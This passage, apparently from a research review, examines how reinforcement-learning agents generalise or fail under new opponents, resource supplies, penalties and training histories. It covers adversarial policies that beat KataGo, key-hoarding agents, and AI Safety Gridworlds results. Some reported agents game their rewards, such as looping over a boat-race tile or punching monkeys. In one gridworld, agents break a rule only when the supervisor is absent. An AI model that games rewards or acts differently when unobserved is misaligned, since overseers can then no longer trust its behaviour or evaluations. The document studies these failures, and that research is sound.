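He and colleagues also tested whether the networks' internal activity could be used to predict where the ball would land. A linear formula explained 41 per cent of the variation in landing position for the standard agent, 55 per cent for Pool and 57 per cent for Chainer. The typical error fell from about 17 pixels to about 14 on a board 82 pixels high. This fits the idea that the self-play agents had learned more about the ball, but the difference is modest.

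Raghu and colleagues got a similar benefit in the attacker-defender game by training an attacker and a defender in turn. The resulting defenders had never played against the uneven attacker, yet they did noticeably better against it than defenders trained only against the optimal attacker.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs are a good test of whether strong agents trained through self-play are also hard to exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned through self-play and is far better than any human.

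Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. An adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

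The best adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that took 4,096 search steps before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo took ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole group.

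Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the same trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. The adversary itself won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not played before.

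In these results, the adversary is clearly different from the opponents KataGo trained against without being stronger. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among very skilled players.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it won 47 per cent of games, still by capturing a ring of stones.

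Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence after more training and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which processes neighbouring points on the board together, with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant points. KataGo's main developer had suggested that the original type of network might judge groups too locally to cope with large rings.

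The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. Every defence worked better when the program used more search steps.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

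The defences made attacks harder and more computationally demanding, but none stopped them. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program, still won 81 per cent of games when KataGo took 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when KataGo took 4,096.

The adversaries' rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against all of them in much the same way. The defended programs apparently learned to handle the rings they had encountered, but not rings in general. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

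Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network does not cause the weakness and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never see the odd positions a bad player would create. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, self-play helps in air hockey and Pong because it produces more varied play than a single script, but falls short in Go because that play is still limited to what similar players do.

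Training against a more diverse population of opponents is one possible remedy. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that aim directly for unexploitable play. Such methods have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Another option is to let the program keep learning while opponents try to exploit it, but it would then no longer be the fixed policy that a zero-shot test measures.

### What a lost match shows

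A defeat shows that the agent's skill did not extend to the positions its opponent created, but it is much weaker evidence about the agent's average level of play. KataGo remained stronger than any human in ordinary games while losing almost every game to an amateurish opponent.

A single type of mistake can be enough to make an agent lose. Raghu and colleagues trained some defenders by having them play the game, and trained other networks to copy the correct move. The copying networks chose the correct move more often but won less, because more of their mistakes turned a winning position into a losing one. An opponent that can steer the game towards such mistakes will beat an agent that plays nearly every other move well.

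What a test shows also depends on how the tester found the opponent. If an adversary trained for weeks against one frozen program beats it, the program has a weakness, but ordinary opponents may not find it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used these weaknesses in KataGo before, although the program had been popular with Go players for years. A good result against a few new scripts, however, doesn't prove that a program has no such weakness.

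These defeats give little reason to think that the agents were pursuing the wrong objective. KataGo's confident predictions suggest that it was trying to win but had misjudged the position, which is a capability failure. The Pong agent's kill shot scored points effectively until the agent met an opponent who could return it.

An earlier adversary built by Wang and colleagues comes closer to revealing a proxy objective, though a simple oversight is the more likely explanation. It beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, a few stray enemy stones stopped a large area from counting as KataGo's. Human players would usually agree to remove such stones before counting, so a program that aimed to be ahead by the human count would have made the same mistake. But the trick worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a program with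 the wrong objective should keep making the mistake when it searches further ahead.

A new opponent usually makes winning harder without showing whether the agent has learned to pursue victory or some other goal. To find out, a tester has to choose an opponent against which those goals lead to different behaviour. SMAC's standard reward, for example, includes points for damage as well as a bonus for victory, and some soldiers have shields that recover when nobody is hitting them. An enemy that kept retreating to restore its shields might reveal whether a team has learned to pursue victory or only damage. If the team could finish the battle but let the enemy recover so that it could attack again, that would be goal misgeneralisation.

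Shah and colleagues gave their sphere-visiting agent a misleading partner. This served the same purpose as an opponent the agent had not trained against, because following the partner no longer meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

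## Agents facing a different supply of resources

A designer can make a resource rarer, remove it or make it plentiful. Making it rarer usually makes the game harder, as a stronger opponent does, so a lower score may mean only that the agent has fewer resources. Making it plentiful usually makes the game easier. It can also show whether an agent values the resource for its own sake, because an agent that does will keep collecting more than it can use.

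### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze game containing keys and chests, adapted from Heist, one of the Procgen games. The agent picks up a key by walking over it, and the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key does not.

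The researchers trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory, which it already had, and spent the rest of the episode trying while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this objective was easier to learn because looking for keys gives the agent more frequent feedback than opening chests, and in training the two went together.

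The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, a result the paper shows only as a curve. This drop alone is weak evidence that the agents learned the wrong objective, because the highest possible return may have fallen too. An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer, and the paper gives the ratios of keys to chests but not the counts.

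Hoarding can also have little effect on the return. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, as in these experiments. An agent that opens three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60 earns about 2.89. If it first spends 60 steps collecting useless keys, and so opens the chests at steps 80, 100 and 120, it earns about 2.72, or 6 per cent less. The loss becomes large only if the agent runs out of time before opening every chest.

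The agents' behavior is better evidence than their scores, because an agent that had merely lost its way would also have scored badly. These agents still found their way through the maze, picked up keys and opened chests, so they had kept the skills they needed. But they used those skills to collect every key, even keys that could not earn them anything, which a lost agent would have had no reason to do. They also chased the keys displayed in their inventory. This is partly a capability failure, since they mistook the display for part of the maze, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to open chests.

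The exact objective is less certain, because "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would also fit much of this behaviour. To distinguish the two, a tester could give an agent one key and place the agent near a chest, with the nearest uncollected key further away. An agent pursuing chests should open the chest at once, while one that collects all the keys first should leave the chest and go to the next key.

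### Counting the surplus keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in 2025 on a 13-by-13 grid, with a mouse as the player. Their mazes had either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, so a difference in this limit cannot explain a lower return. Play ends when the mouse has opened three chests or after 128 steps. The network receives the inventory and the uncollected keys as separate layers, so it is less likely to confuse them.

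The researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The key-rich mazes contain only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse is collecting too many. Agents with low returns in these mazes tended to carry more keys, but they still did well in mazes where keys were scarce. With ordinary training, this pattern persisted until about a tenth of the training mazes had plentiful keys.

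The measure isn't perfect, because a mouse can pick up surplus keys that lie on its way to a chest. Counting the extra steps the mouse takes to fetch them would be more precise.

The test also makes keys plentiful and chests rare at the same time, so an agent might do badly because it has trouble finding the rare chests. Mazes with 3 keys and 3 chests would help to check this. If the agent quickly opened all 3 chests there but hoarded keys when there were 10, the surplus keys would be the more likely cause.

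Agents trained only in mazes with many keys did less well when keys were scarce. They may have learned to head for chests without checking whether they had a key, because keys had always been easy to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not investigate this, but a simple test would be to count how often the mouse goes to a chest when it has no key.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

A resource can also become useless because the player no longer needs it. Shah and colleagues studied this in a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

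One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When the researchers then let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so missed apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps behaved correctly. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

This is good evidence of a proxy objective because the agent was still skilled at collecting both items, the game had become safer, and its rewards in training had come from apples and never from shields. However, Shah and colleagues place its behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

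### Resources and scores in Crafter

Hafner's survival game, Crafter, has many more resources, and they depend on one another. A player whose food, water or rest reaches zero starts losing health and eventually dies. The player can get food from cows or by growing fruit. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron.

The Crafter score summarises how often an agent unlocks each of the game's 22 achievements:

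score = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + ln(1 + s₂) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) / 22] − 1

Here s₁ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks the first achievement, s₂ the percentage for the second, and so on. The logarithms give extra weight to achievements the agent rarely unlocks. An agent that always unlocks 11 achievements and never unlocks the others scores 9.05. If it also found a diamond in 1 per cent of episodes, its score would rise to 9.37. If its success at collecting wood instead fell from 100 to 95 per cent, its score would drop only to 9.03. A score that falls by half therefore does not mean the agent unlocks half as many achievements.

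In Hafner's original study, human experts scored 50.5 and the best agent, DreamerV2, scored 10.0 after a million training steps. Random play scored 1.6.

### Changing how things look and how many there are

In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter* (2022), Stanić, Tang and colleagues changed the appearance of objects in one set of tests and their numbers in another. They trained six types of agent with PPO for a million steps each. Four used either a standard image-processing network or one that keeps the picture at full size, each with or without a memory of earlier steps. The other two were object-centred, meaning that they divided the picture into patches and learned which ones to attend to. One combined the patches directly, and the other first condensed them into eight summaries.

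The table gives average Crafter scores over ten training runs. Where an arrow separates two scores, the first is from the training version of the game and the second is from the test version.

| Agent | Ordinary game throughout | New appearance | Plenty, few enemies → ordinary game | Plenty, many enemies → ordinary game | Plenty, few enemies → scarcity, many enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.3 | 10.5 → 7.3 | 13.1 → 8.8 | 13.4 → 9.2 | 14.6 → 3.0 |
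| Full-size network | 11.6 | 11.8 → 7.7 | 14.5 → 9.8 | 13.9 → 10.2 | 15.4 → 3.3 |
| Standard network with memory | 10.4 | 10.7 → 5.8 | 15.1 → 9.1 | 13.0 → 9.0 | 15.5 → 3.0 |
| Full-size network with memory | 12.1 | 11.9 → 6.8 | 15.0 → 9.8 | 14.7 → 10.5 | 15.3 → 3.4 |
| Object-centred, patches | 11.1 | 11.1 → 8.0 | 18.6 → 12.8 | 15.5 → 10.6 | 17.8 → 4.9 |
| Object-centred, summaries | 10.0 | 10.7 → 7.6 | 13.7 → 8.8 | 14.7 → 9.4 | 15.2 → 4.2 |

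For the appearance test, the researchers drew four versions each of trees, cows, zombies, stones, coal and skeletons. The agents trained with one version of each object and were then tested with only the other three. Scores fell by 3 to 5 points, although the rules and the numbers of objects stayed the same. Stanić and colleagues explain that the agents had to rely on chance or on things that still looked familiar, such as water and iron. Wood is in effect scarce for an agent that doesn't recognise the new trees, even though there are as many trees as before. As with the recoloured Atari games, the lower scores give no information about what the agent was pursuing.

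The object-centred agent that uses patches scored highest on the new objects, at 8.0, but the full-size network scored 7.7 and results varied by about a point between runs. Its lead over the ordinary networks was a little clearer when each new version made up 1 per cent of the objects in training.

In the quantity tests, the researchers changed the numbers of trees, coal, cows, zombies and skeletons. An ordinary world has about 189 trees, 50 pieces of coal and 26 cows. The abundant versions have roughly four times as many of each, and the scarce version averages 52 trees, 12.5 pieces of coal and 6 cows.

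Every agent's score fell by 4 to 6 points when it moved from a world with plentiful resources and few enemies to the ordinary game. Stanić and colleagues conclude that ordinary agents generalise poorly, but the ordinary game is harder for every agent, so a fairer comparison is with agents trained on it. The standard network trained with plentiful resources scored 13.1 in that world and 8.8 in the ordinary game. When trained on the ordinary game, it scored 10.3 there, so most of the fall reflects the harder game. The object-centred agent with patches scored higher in the ordinary game after training with plentiful resources (12.8) than after training on the ordinary game (11.1).

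In a milder version, agents trained with twice the usual supplies and about half the usual enemies. Five of the six then scored higher on average in the ordinary game than agents trained in it, though some differences were tiny. Perhaps plentiful materials gave them more practice at the later achievements.

These comparisons change enemies as well as supplies. The results for agents trained with abundant supplies and many enemies come closest to isolating the effect of scarcity, because the ordinary game has only about a quarter as many of both. Their scores fell even though they had fewer enemies to fight off, so the smaller supplies are probably the cause. Having fewer enemies also makes it harder to earn the achievements for defeating them, which may explain some of the drop. All six agents scored 0.5 to 1.6 points below agents trained on the ordinary game, so being used to abundant supplies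 seems to lower scores modestly.

The most severe test cut supplies to about a fifteenth of their training level and multiplied enemies by 15 or more. Scores fell to between 3.0 and 4.9. It's impossible to tell from these scores whether the agents ran short of materials or whether monsters killed them first. The study also tested no human players in the harsh world and no agents trained there, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

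Stanić and colleagues also moved agents from the ordinary game to one with four times the supplies and few enemies. Most scored slightly higher there. The standard network, for example, went from 10.3 to 11.3, while agents of the same type trained in that world scored 13.1 or more. These scores don't reveal hoarding, because an achievement counts only once per episode, so an agent that kept chopping wood it didn't need would lose only the time it could have spent on something else. To detect hoarding, a tester would have to count the wood, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted keys.

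All the agents in these tests were weak players. The two networks without memory scored about 30 in the ordinary game after 20 million training steps, but the researchers did not report how those agents coped with other supplies of resources. Learning methods have improved. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) reports an average return of 12.2 for an agent called DART after a million steps, compared with 9.0 for DreamerV2 and 14.3 for human experts in Hafner's study. More skilled agents might handle scarcity better.

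*The Energy Society* (2026) simulates language-model agents that work to earn energy. Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round had mixed effects.

### When the agent causes the shortage

Agents can also use up a resource themselves. In another grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more are left, and very slowly when there are none. The best policy is therefore to stop chopping when trees become scarce. The agent keeps learning throughout this game, so this isn't a zero-shot test.

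At first the agent rarely managed to chop anything, and there were usually 10 trees. As it improved, its rewards rose, but it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left. In most of the 256 copies of the game running at once, the trees disappeared, and the agent earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were seven or more trees.

Shah and colleagues classify the collapse as goal misgeneralisation. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward, so its training could have taught it either to chop sustainably or to chop as fast as possible. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the shields, because the agent had little experience of shortages and may not have learned that overcutting would reduce its later rewards. It also took a long time to recover, so it may not have had the skill to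 harvest sustainably when the trees ran out.

In other runs, the researchers stopped trees from growing back once none were left. The agent still cut them all down, and after that no policy could earn anything.

### Removing something the player needs

If a designer removes a resource that a player needs, even a perfect agent will fail. In a maze with chests but no keys, every policy earns zero. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, such a level is non-distinguishing because all policies are equally good by the intended reward. The agent's behaviour may still be informative. One that kept walking from chest to chest without a key might have learned to pursue visits to chests, or it might be searching for a key. To tell which, the tester would need to check whether it explored new parts of the maze or returned to chests it had already visited.

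In Crafter, removing a resource can make some achievements impossible while leaving the rest within reach. Without coal, a player cannot collect coal, make an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, or mine a diamond. A perfect player would still unlock the other 18 achievements every time, but the highest possible score would fall from 100 to about 43. Removing all the cows would lower it only to about 81, because the player could still live on fruit and would lose only the achievement for eating a cow.

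Making a resource merely rarer can have the same effect by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed walls at random in their mazes, and these sometimes cut off keys or chests. To find the best possible return in each maze, they used the following procedure:

1. A program calculates the shortest path between every pair of objects, and from the mouse's starting point to each object. Any distance over 128 steps counts as infinite, because play would end first.
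2. The program lists every order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests, with enough keys in hand before each chest. There are 21,600 such orders, both with 3 keys and 10 chests and with 10 keys and 3 chests.
3. It adds up the path lengths in each order to find when each chest would open, and calculates the discounted return.
4. The highest of these returns is the best possible. On the way to one object the mouse may run into another, but this can only help, and another order on the list already covers it.

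A return of zero from this calculation means the mouse cannot open any chest, and a return of about 1 means it can open only one. The tester can discard such mazes or compare the agent's return with the highest possible return in each.

Crafter's worlds are too large for this kind of calculation. Stanić and colleagues state that all the achievements remain possible after their changes. But 12.5 pieces of coal is an average, and some worlds may have much less, or have it only in places that are hard to reach. A tester could count the resources in each generated world and check that the player can get to them. People or newly trained agents could then play the same worlds to test whether a player can gather enough to finish before starving or being killed by a zombie.

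## Agents facing new penalties and altered rewards

A new penalty may change only how many points an action is worth, whereas a shortage of coal changes what a player can do. An agent that has stopped learning won't react to a penalty it can't observe. If the penalty is for punching, a tester can work out the agent's new score without running the new version, by counting the punches in old recordings and subtracting the penalties from the original score.

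### Hidden, visible and announced penalties

A designer can hide a penalty from the agent, tie it to something visible, or include it in the agent's input. The table applies these designs to the invented game in which an agent collects berries from bushes.

| Penalty | Change to the berry game | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Six bushes cost 2 points but look like the rest | How often the agent already visits those bushes |
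| Visible | Six bushes have red thorns, and red things hurt in training | Whether the agent avoids a known sign of harm on a new object |
| Announced | The agent receives a number, the most scratches it may get | Whether the agent adjusts its route to the number |

Testing an agent with a hidden penalty measures a habit it already had. This is useful if the designers always wanted the agent to avoid the penalised action, but it can't show how the agent would respond to being penalised. A penalty marked by a visible sign can change the agent's behaviour if the agent learned during training what the sign means. If the agent is instead told the size of the penalty as a number, that number must have varied during training, because otherwise the network never learned to use it.

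The size of the fall in score is especially uninformative for a hidden penalty. If the penalty changes nothing else in the game, the performance change defined earlier reduces to

performance change = −c × (n − m) / |S − R|

where c is the penalty for each action, n is how often the agent performs the action per game, m is how often random play does, and S and R are their scores on the original game. Suppose an agent scores 5,000 in a shooting game with 60 shots, and random play scores 500 with 40 shots. A penalty of 50 per shot gives a performance change of −0.22, and a penalty of 500 gives −2.2, although the agent plays identically in both cases. If the agent fired less often than random play, the penalty would even show up as an improvement.

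### Punching monkeys instead of rescuing the joey

In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor, and monkeys are holding her joey at the top. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, reaching fairly high scores without completing levels. The HackAtari paper, also by Delfosse and colleagues, reports that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as the rescue described in the manual. Agents behave the same way in the rewritten JAXtari version.

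To get agents to rescue the joey, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards it. At each step, the agent earned 1 point for every pixel it moved in the correct direction along its floor and 0.2 points for every pixel it climbed. Agents with this reward completed the level. They also received a shorter list of object properties than agents without the reward, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement.

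Blüml and colleagues cite Kangaroo as a case of misalignment between the goals of agents and people. That description is fair, but the cause differs from CoinRun, where the reward matched the designers' aim. In Kangaroo, punching earned more points than the rescue, so the agents learned to punch. Watching them play the original game is enough to discover the problem.

The designers' intention is also less clear than the manual's story suggests. The HackAtari paper reproduces another description of the game, in which the aim is to score as many points as possible while rescuing the joey. A person who cared mainly about points might stay with the monkeys too.

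Agents neglect the joey for other reasons besides points. New agents learned to reach it when they trained without monkeys or coconuts and started each game on a random floor. New agents trained with only the dangers removed had scored 0, so agents apparently also had to start close enough to find the joey by chance.

Agents trained on the original game averaged 1,838 points there and 0 when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. This fits an agent that pursues punching, but an agent that had never learned to climb to the joey would also score 0. Nobody has shown that these agents could reach the joey, so the result doesn't establish goal misgeneralisation.

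### Turning points into penalties

JAXtari includes many edits that punish an action or reverse the value of an object:

| Game | Altered reward |
|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Punching monkeys costs points |
| Phoenix | Each shot costs 50 points |
| Gravitar | Each shot costs 100 points, and each enemy killed earns 500 |
| Frostbite | Catching fish, normally worth 200 points each, costs points |
| Q\*bert | Collecting items costs points |
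| Freeway | Getting too close to a car costs 1 point, as much as a crossing earns |

Other edits penalize shooting and killing in Alien, Beam Rider and Seaquest. Delfosse and colleagues chart the performance change for each game and modification, but their text doesn't give separate figures for penalties. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a fish that loses points looks the same as one that earns them, so an agent trained on the original game has no reason to avoid shooting it.

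These edits are more useful for training new agents, although the numbers in the table can be misleading. JAXtari uses reward clipping, a common Atari practice that turns every reward during training into +1, 0 or −1. In the Gravitar variant, an agent that kills one enemy with every three shots loses 300 points and gains 500, for a net gain of 200. After clipping, it loses 3 and gains 1. Shooting yields a net gain under the designer's rewards whenever more than one shot in five kills an enemy, but never under the clipped rewards. With clipping, rescuing the joey in Kangaroo also can't count for more than a punch, however many points the game awards for the rescue.

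In one experiment in the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues replaced the reward in Seaquest, a submarine game, to encourage agents to play more peacefully, by rescuing divers instead of concentrating on shooting. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the new reward function from a description of the game and its objects, giving agents 0.1 for each diver and 0.05 for destroying an enemy. PPO agents trained on this function learned to collect its rewards, but because destroying enemies was still rewarded, a rising reward doesn't by itself show that the agents became peaceful.

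Replacing a reward can also create a new problem. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues tried to teach agents to pass between pairs of flags by rewarding them for their position relative to the flags. One agent learned to stop and stay between two flags. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

Both experiments show what agents learn when they train on a new reward, but not how an agent that had already mastered the old game would respond.

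### Scoring agents on something they cannot see

Some researchers use a hidden penalty to check whether an agent's training reward left out something important. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small games for this purpose in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. In most of the games, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and play ends after at most 100 steps.

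In one game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route that leaves it movable. A hidden score deducts 10 points from the visible reward if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. If the shorter route takes 10 steps and the longer one 12, the shorter route gets a visible reward of 40 but a hidden score of 30, while the longer route gets 38 on both. An agent that stands still all game leaves the box alone but gets −100 on both, so the hidden score measures success at the task as well as safety.

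Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, which extends DQN, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Both agents learned to earn high visible rewards in the box game while ignoring what happened to the box. In a boat race that gave 3 points for entering certain tiles in the right direction, both went back and forth over a tile instead of completing laps.

Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent by a rule it had no chance to learn, although this may seem unfair. They argue that real reward functions will often be incomplete, and that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective. They also point out that such errors don't correct themselves. An agent that keeps falling into a visible hazard loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve with further training, but the visible reward gives it no incentive to spare the box. This is a convincing reason to study the problem,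 but a low hidden score is a weak test of a particular agent because it mostly reflects a gap in the reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley built a more complex test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent does tasks in this world, and a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has left. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that each of the earlier gridworlds has only one possible side effect, which is immediate, while SafeLife generates new worlds with many opportunities for damage.

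SafeLife measures reward and side effects separately. After an episode ends, the game keeps running without the agent, and the side-effect score uses an average over those steps so that a temporary disturbance doesn't distort it. The first agents were good at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

SafeLife can also penalize the agent for side effects at every training step. Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted this penalty from the reward. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used it to train a separate safety agent, then measured side effects in worlds that the agents had not trained in, without changing the penalty.

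*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapt the 2017 gridworlds for language-model agents.

### Signs of danger

Agents trained both with and without a penalty can learn to use a visible sign of when it applies. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short route only when the supervisor was absent, although the designers wanted them to avoid the tile every time. Tests run only with the supervisor present would not have revealed this problem.

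The lava world in the same collection is closer to a zero-shot test of a known danger. The agent trains on a single map, where it must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Rainbow's average return on the test maps was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, losing 100 points.

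The agents' failure was one of capability, since they did nothing else well. They had met lava in training, but an agent trained on a single map can succeed by memorising a route without learning to avoid lava wherever it appears. A fairer test of whether agents recognise danger would first train them on many maps.

JAXtari has two edits to Kangaroo that could be combined. One kills the player for touching a bell, and the other replaces the picture of the bell with a danger sign. Most people would understand this visible penalty at once. An agent that had only played Kangaroo would never have seen the sign, so touching it would show that the agent lacked general knowledge, not what it was pursuing.

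### Changing the limit on costs

An agent that receives information about a danger doesn't necessarily avoid it. Leike and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld where they had to cross an island without touching the water, and gave them their distance from the water at every step. Both A2C and Rainbow still entered the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm treats that distance as a constraint on its actions.

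Other methods are designed to use one. They record costs, such as collisions, separately from rewards, and aim to

maximise the expected return, while keeping the expected total cost at or below κ

where κ is a limit that the user sets. If the policy receives κ as an input, the user can change the limit after training.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy trained on recorded episodes that takes a requested return and a cost limit as inputs. The researchers varied the limit without further training and kept the requested return the same. The actual cost rose and fell with the limit and stayed below it. They also trained a simpler network to imitate the recorded actions, with the limit as an input. This network adapted somewhat while the limit was within the range of the recorded costs. When the limit exceeded the highest recorded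 cost, the network's actual cost rose sharply in one task, and its reward fell considerably in others.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method that also adapts to limits not used in training. The researchers found it much safer than the methods they compared it with and derived bounds on how far it could exceed an unfamiliar limit.

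*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that adapt to a new task during the test while keeping to a safety budget set by the user. Their network weights stay fixed, but they use signals about the costs they incur, so they are an exception to the rule that a trained agent can't respond to a new score. According to the paper, the method doesn't remove the risk from hazards that nobody has modelled.

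When an agent's cost closely follows the limit, the agent may be treating the limit as a ceiling and accepting more cost only when this earns more reward, or it may simply be using up whatever it is allowed. A tester could tell these apart with a level where extra cost earns no extra reward. In the berry game, that could be a field with six full bushes without thorns and six with thorns. An agent that treats the limit as a ceiling should get no scratches there, even if it is allowed four.

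All these studies change the limit on a known cost. They don't test whether an agent that has learned to limit collisions would also avoid a kind of harm that wasn't counted as a cost in training.

### The missing experiment

There is much less direct evidence about penalties added after training than about new opponents. Researchers have tested StarCraft teams against dozens of unfamiliar enemies and played thousands of games against KataGo, but they have not run a comparable experiment in which they give a trained agent a new penalty it can recognise and measure whether its behaviour changes.

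JAXtari's Frostbite would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train agents on versions in which the agent loses points for touching anything with a red outline. They would put the outline on several kinds of object but never on fish, which would always earn points. In the test, they would outline the fish in red too and count how many the agent caught.

An agent that avoided the outlined fish would have applied the sign to a new object. One that kept catching them might be pursuing fish regardless of points, or it might have learned only which outlined objects to avoid. The researchers could check by outlining an unfamiliar object that had never affected the score. If the agent avoided that object but still chased the outlined fish, this would be fairly good evidence that fish had become a proxy objective. They would also need to test an outline in a colour that had no meaning in training,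 since an agent might avoid outlined fish merely because they looked strange.

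## How the training history shapes the objective

Most of the experiments so far took a trained agent and changed the game. Researchers can also vary the training and test all the agents on the same levels. If agents with different training then pursue different things consistently across runs, the training is the likely cause.

### How many moved coins it takes

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, their agents generally ran past it. An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so it is hard to say exactly how often they ignored it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in their paper *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that picked at random among three ways of moving right. The trained agent was also better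 at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Making the coin invisible gives a better comparison because it leaves the agent's other skills unchanged. Shah and colleagues trained agents with a different algorithm, and these agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than an agent that ignored it would, so the coin may have slightly influenced some agents.

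Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

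A little variety helped less in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues started with the cheese always in the top right corner, then put it anywhere in a region around that corner, which they gradually enlarged. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin usually got nothing.

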